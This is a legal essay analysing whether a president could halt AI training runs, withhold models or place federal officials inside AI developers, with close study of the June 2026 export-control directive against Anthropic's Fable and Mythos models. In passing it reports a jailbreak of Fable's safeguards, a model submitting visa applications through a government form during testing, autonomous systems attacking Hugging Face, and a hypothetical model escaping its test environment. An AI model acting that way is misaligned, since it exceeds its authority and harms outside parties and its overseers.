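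The Court also cited the steel case. It accepted that the public had a strong interest in fighting the virus, but compared the eviction ban to Truman's order to seize the steel mills, which the government had also defended as necessary to prevent a catastrophe. The ban restricted landlords without taking possession of their apartments, so the majority was applying the steel case to a restriction. This supports the view that Order 1 also needs a source of law.

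A court might or might not consider Order 1 a major question. The order would affect few companies, but a 90-day halt could cost several of them hundreds of millions of dollars each, and it would interrupt one of the country's largest investments on a subject that Congress is debating. A president would stress the military danger. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by two other justices, argued in his dissent in the tariff case that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Rozenshtein adds that the Defense Production Act is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress clearly meant to authorize some compulsion. He thinks the doctrine would matter more the further a demand went beyond priority access to existing products.

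The doctrine may not decide the case. Even without applying it, a court could uphold the order only if it read the word "allocate" to authorize a halt or found a foreign interest in the developer's chips.

### Whether export controls can reach training

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government require a license to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its California office, the rules also treat this as an export to that person's country, although permanent residents and some refugees are exempt.

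Training a model exports nothing as long as the weights stay in the United States and only Americans and exempt foreigners work with them. The act also covers "in-country transfers," but the term means transfers within a foreign country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied these controls to finished models, which a developer can release to foreigners. The department has much less to regulate when a model is unfinished and nobody outside the company can use it.

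Export controls could still disrupt a run. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and a license requirement for the technology they work on might keep them off the project until Commerce approved each one. A run using data centers in several countries might need licenses to move weights between them. The developer could continue by changing its staff or its computers, whereas Order 1 would stop the run whoever worked on it.

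The act comes closest to covering training where it lets the President control what Americans do, anywhere in the world, in connection with specific nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military intelligence. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that Americans might need a license to help train a model if they knew a company based in China would use it for such purposes. A president could try to extend this to a domestic run that might produce a model able to help design a biological weapon. The developer would reply that the run relates to no specific weapon, and that building a general-purpose model with a dangerous ability is different from working on a weapon. A court would probably agree unless the government had evidence about a particular run.

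### What Congress's silence is worth

If none of the three statutes fits, the president has to argue that the order falls in Jackson's second category. These statutes let presidents allocate scarce resources, restrict foreign property and control exports, each under conditions, and the developer would argue that a president who ignores all those conditions acts against the will of Congress. Burton and Clark might have accepted this argument if one of the statutes had set out a procedure for dealing with dangerous domestic technology, but none does. The better view is that the conditions explain why the statutes don't authorize Order 1 but are only weak evidence that Congress meant to forbid it.

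Bills that have not passed have no legal force, but each side could use them to argue about what Congress wants. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A developer could argue that nobody would propose this power if the President already had it, and a president could answer that legislators often write bills to clarify existing powers.

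Congress's failure to pass these bills is equally ambiguous. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House but none had reached the floor. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found three competing proposals in the Senate and no timetable for voting on them. A crowded calendar is little evidence of what a majority thinks of pausing AI training, whereas Frankfurter had a recorded vote to rely on.

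### Three bills that would change the answer

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Bill | Approval before release | Limits on development | Who tests the models | Status in early December 2026 |
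|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Required for advanced models | Mainly a licensing system for releases | Independent organizations | Schiff announced its introduction on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | The Secretary of Commerce could block a release | Emergency halting orders; limits on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to development | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft, published December 2 |
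| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | Proposed, with no Republican formally backing the new version |

None of the three proposals is law. Targeted News Service carried the release of the SAFE draft, which its sponsors circulated for comment before formally introducing a bill, and carried Schiff's announcement a day later. Any proposal that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to start again.

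The MONITOR Act would help a president withhold a finished model more than it would help one stop a training run, because it centers on approval, which comes after training and before release. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but it sets the fewest rules for how companies develop one.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to authorizing Order 1. It would allow the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. Computing is one of those inputs, so a limit on it could work much like the threshold in Order 1. But most of the act's measures would not begin for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

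The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but it may not cover a ban on every large training run. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described it as "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger." An order against one developer whose half-trained model had broken out of its test environment would fit her description much better than Order 1 does.

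A president who expected to act alone might even be worse off if the SAFE AI Act passed. With the full support of Congress, he could halt models that met the Act's conditions. But if he went beyond those conditions, for example by issuing Order 1 during the 18 months before the limits on development took effect, the developer could argue that he had bypassed a procedure set by Congress, an argument developers cannot yet make.

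## Judging an order to withhold or withdraw a model: the directives of 2026

Export law barely applies to a training run inside the United States, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied it to two finished models, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. That directive is the closest real counterpart to Order 2, which bars a developer from releasing a named model until the Secretary of Commerce approves. Before and after the directive, officials mostly asked companies to hold models back or submit them for review. The events of June partly determine how free a company was to refuse the later requests.

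### From an objection to a voluntary review

In April 2026 the White House objected to wider access to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An objection like this has no legal force, but the company learns from it what officials might later try to stop by other means.

On June 2 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), an executive order with a more formal procedure. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other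 trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This disclaimer means only that the section creates no such power, and it does not promise that the government will not block a release. A later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law, and another prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. Commerce therefore did not violate the order when it demanded a license under export law ten days later, and Anthropic could not have sued on the ground that it had.

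### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos, on June 9. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing, called administration officials. It shared a report describing a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and failed. Axios' Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The caller cited a national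 security threat but gave no details.

Anthropic did not receive a written order until 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a license before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. It would last until the department revised or rescinded it, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported.

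Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not forbid it to serve. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. It had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to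 jailbreaks, so applying this standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments." It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

The government gave a different account. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyberweapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts and treats the strength of the safeguards as an unresolved question of fact. Lutnick gave a reason in his letter that was more closely tied to export law. Officials feared that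 military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line." However, Anthropic had given her the report, and she was judging only that document, while the government may have known more.

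The two sides were partly arguing about different dangers. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had produced little. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the bar set by Mythos, which suggests that the government was worried about what a better jailbreak might release. If so, the fact that other models could find the same minor bugs did not address that concern. But Lutnick would still have needed evidence that a better jailbreak was likely, and Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

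### The "is informed" letter and its legal grounds

Lutnick used an *"is informed" letter*. With such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, can privately notify a single company that it now needs a license for a specific export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation.

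BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters usually concern particular buyers who may be involved in weapons programs, and a public rule often follows. The June letter named no buyer and covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth Just Security called unprecedented.

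Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

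The regulation on military intelligence does not fit a worldwide ban well. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it concerns users from a defined list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter also kept out Canadians. Lutnick also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. He could have argued that a narrower ban would be easy to evade because a hostile intelligence service can recruit a Canadian or pretend to be one. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of misuse some factual basis, but finds no precedent for extending these grounds to every foreign person.

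The emerging technology ground raises a procedural question. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the act. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

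If Kessler was wrong, the executive branch skipped a procedure that Congress had set, which is the defect Burton and Clark found in Truman's order. That defect would count against the directive even if everything Lutnick feared about Fable was true.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Even a perfect procedure would not have helped the government if Anthropic was exporting nothing. When someone uses Fable, their prompt travels to a server that runs the model and sends back an answer, while the model's weights stay on the server.

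To cover users inside the United States, the government needed the *deemed-export rule*, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country as an export. The rule applies only to a "release," so the legality of much of the June directive depends on whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing it.

Export law applies differently to a model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model, and Rozenshtein considers each in turn. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the Anthropic employees who work with them directly. It might also prevent some of the researchers best able to fix the flaw that worried the government from working on it.

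Applying export controls to the models' answers is more ambitious. Export regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable explained to a foreign user how to build such software, the user would clearly have received that information. But as Harvard Law Review notes, Lutnick's letter named the two models and mentioned neither their answers nor any controlled item those answers would help develop. An answer that nobody has asked for yet is also only potential information, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

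That leaves access to the running model, which is what the letter restricted. But in advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, provided the user received no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power to control remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had it. A bill that has passed only one chamber is modest evidence of what existing law means, but this one is consistent with BIS's longstanding reading.

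The best argument Commerce could make in reply is that access which lets a user copy a model amounts to releasing it. Through distillation, a rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, copying some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign developers such as DeepSeek do this.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to the object code of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code, which people can barely read. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule leaves out object code. If the chance of reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a model's answers one.

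The letter also covered sending the models abroad, which counts as an export without any deemed-export rule. But a customer in Paris, like one in Chicago, receives only an answer from a server.

Rozenshtein judged the legal framework plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg made the letter public. With the text in hand, the essay in Harvard Law Review called the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain," which fits the letter better than Rozenshtein's judgment does. Commerce could probably have controlled the weights. It had an arguable case for controlling some dangerous answers if it had identified them, but a weak case for controlling all foreign use of the models.

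### Eighteen days and an unfinished lawsuit

On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. It let a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the ban. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

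Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had received notice and would begin restoring access on July 1. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He did not say in that phrase what had changed in the model or its safeguards.

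Meanwhile a customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. The American legal-technology company, which had employees in Canada, alleged that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was integral to its platform, and that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also disputed that access to a model is a release, and raised a free-speech objection based on a statutory exemption for informational materials. It asked the judge to vacate the directive and signaled that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

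Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The suit had been pending for seven days when Lutnick withdrew the controls. Even the judge in the 2010 drilling case, who moved quickly, took fifteen days from complaint to injunction. A directive that lasts less than three weeks can therefore take effect and end before a court rules. Commerce remains free to issue another on the same legal theory, a risk also suggested by the title of Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

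A customer sued while Anthropic negotiated, which is telling because a customer has less to lose by suing. Anthropic was already fighting the government over its designation as a supply chain risk, the subject of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A second lawsuit might have delayed the talks that got its models back. A developer also has more models to release after the disputed one, and officials can make each release easy or hard.

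### What the directive means for Order 2

The government never took possession of anything. No official ran Fable, copied its weights or directed Anthropic's engineers, who switched the models off and later back on themselves. Anthropic kept legal control of its business, except for deciding who could use two of its products. By the markers drawn from Truman's order, the directive was a restriction rather than a seizure, even though it covered a model that the company said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

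Lutnick also relied on a statute rather than on any inherent power of the President. Congress has attached penalties to violations of export law, and Order 1 would lack such penalties if no statute supported it. Relying on a statute also let the government argue that it was acting within Jackson's first category. If the statute does not cover access to a model, that argument fails, and the government would have to rely on the President's own powers in a field where Congress has legislated in detail. A court might then apply Jackson's third category. The administration's choice is little evidence of whether it believed in an inherent power, since any careful lawyer would cite an available statute.

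The directive is a weaker precedent for Order 2 than its effect suggests. Order 2 keeps a model from everyone, including Americans, but export law does not govern an American company's service to an American customer inside the United States. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners in time. If the company learned to verify nationality, an identical letter would cut off foreigners and leave the model on sale to Americans. A president who wanted to withhold a model from the whole public would need another statute, such as the MONITOR Act with its approval system, or would have to rely on inherent power.

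A court would also have to decide whether to judge such a directive by its wording or by its effect. The government could say that Anthropic chose to comply more broadly than the wording required. Anthropic could reply that it had no choice, because the ban took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties. Anthropic's argument is stronger, at least for the first days. If Lutnick had allowed three weeks to build identity checks, the shutdown of American accounts would look much more like the company's own decision.

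The June directive was harsher than Order 2 in one respect. Order 2 lets the developer keep studying its finished model and using it internally, but the June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models for two weeks. If a company uses its best model to help build the next one, restricting access to that model could delay training even if the rule never mentions training.

The timing of an order also affects who is likely to challenge it. Withdrawing a model harms customers who have contracts and have built products on it, and any of them may sue, as Legion did. If officials act before a model is released, it has no customers, and the only party with an obvious injury is the developer, which has the strongest reasons to stay on good terms with those officials.

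### Getting the same result without an order

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The company had shown the government the model's abilities beforehand and limited the release at the government's request. Mayer Brown reports that OpenAI called this a "short-term step" on the way to general availability.

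For everyone not on the list, the result was the same as under Order 2. They could not use a finished model until the government was satisfied. But no official had cited a statute, OpenAI faced no stated penalty for refusing, and customers waiting for GPT-5.6 had no directive they could ask a judge to vacate.

One person familiar with the Anthropic episode told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime," because companies would not dare to cross the White House. An administration official said, more mildly, that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump's order had disclaimed any mandatory preclearance. The official's remark created no legal requirement either, but a developer planning a release would have been unwise to ignore it.

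Such compliance is not always voluntary. In the 1 p.m. call, officials gave Anthropic a specific demand with a deadline, and the government acted the same afternoon. If Anthropic had pulled the models at 2:30, it could fairly have said that officials forced it to. OpenAI would have a harder time saying so, because it publicly described its staged release as the best path to wider availability, and cooperating with the government was arguably good business. The threat, if there was one, was what had happened to its closest competitor two weeks before. A court would probably call the release voluntary unless someone produced evidence of a demand.

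Informal pressure can be proper. A developer may welcome a warning about its model, and a phone call can fix in an afternoon a problem that a formal order would take weeks to reach. But officials who get their way by phone don't have to name a statute, record their evidence or explain why they acted against only one company. The judges in the wind cases, by contrast, could read the orders and ask whether the reasons matched the halt.

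### Reviews, an accord and a task force

In August the administration completed a draft of the review framework that the June 2 order had called for. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others came to Washington on August 4 to discuss it. According to Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only the companies that might take part would know the details. Participation was voluntary. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers disliked the secrecy. A company cannot follow a standard it has not seen, so the framework could hardly bind companies that were not shown it.

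On September 29, Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which changes only the government's vocabulary and requires nothing of developers. Agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence," but the legal definition stays the same for now (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

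Executives from major AI companies signed an accord at the White House the same day. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that calls for stronger internal controls and reviews of AI models. Trump has called it "morally binding," which implies that it is not legally binding. A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation and its relations with the White House, but no court would fine it for the breach alone.

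On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Five days later, it responded to a report from Anthropic that one of the company's models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form during testing. The task force said that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this process "is not optional." Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it left penalties and enforcement unclear.

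The task force cited no statute in that statement. It mentioned the September accord and a "critical national security obligation," but a president's advisers cannot create a legal duty by declaring one, any more than Truman could. Other laws may require a company to report a particular incident or pay for the damage. The October statement adds pressure on top of those duties. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI companies.

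| Measure in 2026 | What the government wanted | Did it legally bind companies? | Did it reach training or testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April objection | No wider access to Mythos | No | No |
| June 2 executive order | Up to 30 days' access before a model goes to other partners | No | Only if a developer asks about a model under development |
| June 12 letter | A license before any foreign national uses either model | Yes, on its face, until June 30 | Indirectly, by barring foreign employees |
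| August review framework | Review of models before release | No | The terms are not public |
| September 29 executive order | A new name for AI | No, only federal agencies | No |
| September 29 accord | Stronger internal controls and model reviews | No | Perhaps, through a company's own controls |
| October 9 statement | Immediate reporting and repair of incidents | It cited no statute or penalty | It covers incidents during tests but stops no test |

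Apart from the June letter, these measures depended on companies' cooperation, and none ordered a developer to stop a training run. The task force might propose something stronger. It adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting commissioned a report on risks, including "model control and accountability," and did not discuss new laws or rules.

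Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the task force's leaders, has vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. He made the threat in an interview described in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The June letter makes the threat believable, but his words could also hurt the government in court. Export law allows Commerce to restrict technology because of where it may go and who may use it, not because its developer refuses to cooperate. If a letter followed a dispute over incident reports, the developer would quote Michael to argue that the stated security reason was a pretext, and a judge might take note, as the judge in the Revolution Wind case did of the Interior Secretary's interviews.

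## Judging an order that places federal officials inside a developer

Order 3 puts a federal official inside an AI company, which none of the government's 2026 measures did, and lets that official stop training runs. Federal officials already work inside many American businesses, with powers that range from inspecting the accounts to running the company. In each case, they are there under a statute, under a contract or with the company's consent.

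### From observer to conservator

An observer attends meetings, reads what the company hands over and reports to Washington. An inspector has access to the company's systems and can open the logs, test the model and question engineers without waiting for the company to volunteer anything. Observers and inspectors gather information but make no decisions for the company. An official with a veto can stop a training run or a release but cannot order one. A *conservator* takes over the powers of the managers and directors and runs the business.

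The government takes control of the whole company only when a conservator takes over. The managers then have whatever authority the conservator leaves them, like the steel company presidents whom Sawyer made operating managers in 1952.

The veto is the hard case because an official can use it to bargain for control over other decisions, such as hiring. How much control the official gains depends less on the order's wording than on how badly the company needs the official's approval.

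### Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and mine inspectors

The National Bank Act lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, teams of examiners have long worked on site year-round. An examiner who dislikes what a trading desk is doing cannot simply close it. The agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, but it must usually serve a notice of charges and offer a hearing first.

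The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Its regulations require the plant's owner to give them rent-free office space and the same access as regular employees. The Atomic Energy Act authorizes the inspections, and the owner accepts them along with its license. The inspectors report problems, and the commission decides whether to order a shutdown. The act treats operating a plant as a separate power with its own conditions. If Congress has declared a war or national emergency, the commission may operate a licensed plant itself, and the government must pay just compensation.

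Federal mine inspectors come closest to the official in Order 3. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must order miners out of the affected area at once, without asking a judge. But Congress set conditions on this veto that Order 3 lacks. The law specifies what the inspector has to find, the inspector's order covers only the dangerous area and lasts only until the danger ends, and the mine's operator can contest it before an independent commission.

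Foreign investment agreements can place a different kind of insider in a company. When a foreign company wants to buy a sensitive American business, a committee of federal agencies reviews the deal, and the President can block it. To save the deal, the companies often sign a national security agreement. It may require a government-approved security officer who controls access to sensitive systems and reports violations. The company usually pays the officer. The company has agreed to the arrangement, although a statute gives the government its bargaining power.

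### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the Federal Housing Finance Agency took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders. Both companies kept their names, employees and shareholders. But the agency, as conservator, acquired all the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers, and it still held those powers seventeen years later.

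Legally, this was at least as complete as Truman's control of the steel mills, but the agency was acting under a statute Congress had passed less than two months earlier. The statute allowed the agency to appoint itself conservator on any of several grounds, including the consent of a company's board, and both boards consented.

In 2012 the agency agreed that the companies would pay nearly all their profits to the Treasury, and shareholders sued. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court rejected their claim that the agency had exceeded its statutory powers. The statute let the agency, as conservator, serve its own interests, and through them the public's, even where another course would have been better for the companies. It also barred courts from interfering with the conservator's authorized acts. The Court did find that Congress had unconstitutionally limited the President's power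 to remove the agency's director, but that defect did not undo the conservatorship.

Congress could write a similar law for AI developers, but it has not. Without one, a president who sent in a conservator would be repeating Truman's order almost exactly.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

U.S. Steel was among the companies whose mills Truman seized. In January 2025, President Biden blocked its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. President Trump allowed the sale in June, after the companies agreed to give the government a lasting say over U.S. Steel. They signed a national security agreement and gave the government a *golden share*, a single share that carries vetoes but no right to profits.

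The company now needs the President's consent to move its headquarters, reduce its promised investments, shift production and jobs abroad or, in some cases, close or idle American plants. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after Lutnick warned that the President would use the share. A veto over idling a plant amounts to an order to keep it running, which is what Truman wanted in 1952.

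The government makes the final decision on a list of subjects, and the company decides the rest. The President did not have to claim inherent power over the steel industry, because the companies had signed an agreement. They signed under pressure, since the sale would otherwise have failed, but they could have given up the sale and continued making steel. Under Order 3, a developer could avoid having federal officials inside the company only by giving up the training itself.

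A president could try to copy the bargain by asking for a veto over training runs in return for something a developer wants, such as approval of a large foreign investment. He would need legal authority to grant or refuse that approval, and the veto would cover only developers who accepted the deal.

| Insider | Can they stop the work? | Why the company lets them in |
|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | Not on their own; their agency can, usually after a hearing | Statute |
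| Resident nuclear inspectors | No; the commission can | Statute and license |
| Mine inspectors | Yes, in an area of imminent danger | Statute |
| Security officers under foreign-investment agreements | They can block access to sensitive systems | Agreement, backed by statute |
| The President, through the golden share | He can veto listed decisions, including some plant closures | Agreement |
| Conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Yes, and can order it to continue | Statute, with the boards' consent |

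### Whether an inspector needs a warrant

In 1975 a federal safety inspector without a warrant asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing company in Pocatello, Idaho. A statute allowed the inspection, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant once the owner refused. The government did not have to suspect a violation to get one, because a judge could issue it on the ground that officials had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

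If an act of Congress could not let that inspector enter without a warrant over the owner's objection, an executive order alone could hardly give the official in Order 3 that power.

Penalties for refusing an inspection raise a related problem. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused risked arrest on the spot, up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule. They held that the owner must be able to ask a neutral decisionmaker to review the demand before facing a penalty, a safeguard called *precompliance review*.

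The safeguard places little burden on the government. An officer can write an administrative subpoena on a simple form, without evidence of a violation, and it is reviewed only if the owner objects. If the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will alter the records, he can guard them until the hearing. The Court cited a 2002 count of about 335 subpoena powers across the federal executive branch. It also did not rule out searches with consent, in emergencies, or under warrants that a judge issues without notifying the business.

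The Fourth Amendment is a manageable obstacle for a federal official who wants training logs, provided some statute grants the power to subpoena them. The Defense Production Act may do so, if it is still in force, because it lets the President inspect records and premises for the act's purposes. But a subpoena compels a developer to produce documents, and an inspection warrant normally authorizes a particular inspection. Even repeated subpoenas or warrants seem unlikely to entitle an official to stay at the developer's offices for as long as the President likes.

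### Whether AI development is a closely regulated industry

Courts apply a looser rule to *closely regulated industries*, whose owners have little reason to expect privacy from inspectors. In the hotel case, the U.S. Supreme Court said it had identified only four in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Even in these industries, a warrantless inspection program must serve a substantial government interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must make inspections certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant.

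The government could reasonably argue that the looser rule applies because AI development is dangerous. The majority distinguished hotels from the four industries partly because hotels "are not intrinsically dangerous," and Rory Little, writing on SCOTUSblog, thought the decision appeared to confine the rule to industries that are. Developers would find it harder than hotel owners to claim that they are harmless. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's own autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and harm of that kind can happen before a developer sells anything.

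Lower courts have not always read the hotel case strictly either. In *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless searches of a massage business, although the owner argued that the hotel case had changed the law. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

The argument from regulation is much weaker. The looser rule depends on regulation so thorough that anyone entering the trade knows inspectors will come. The majority in the hotel case refused to count business licenses, taxes and sanitary standards, because ordinary companies face the same kinds of rules. No federal statute licenses training runs or schedules inspections of them. A president cannot make up for this by announcing inspections in the order itself, because the third condition requires a statute that limits the inspectors' discretion.

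AI development therefore probably does not qualify today, no matter how dangerous a court thinks it is. A law like the SAFE AI draft, which would place government evaluators inside the companies, could change that.

### Cedar Point and the right to keep people out

A developer could also object to the official's physical presence. California once required farms to admit union organizers for up to three hours a day on as many as 120 days a year. Two growers sued, and in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6-3 that the state had taken property. The Court reasoned that owners have a basic right to keep other people out, and that California had appropriated that right for the organizers' benefit.

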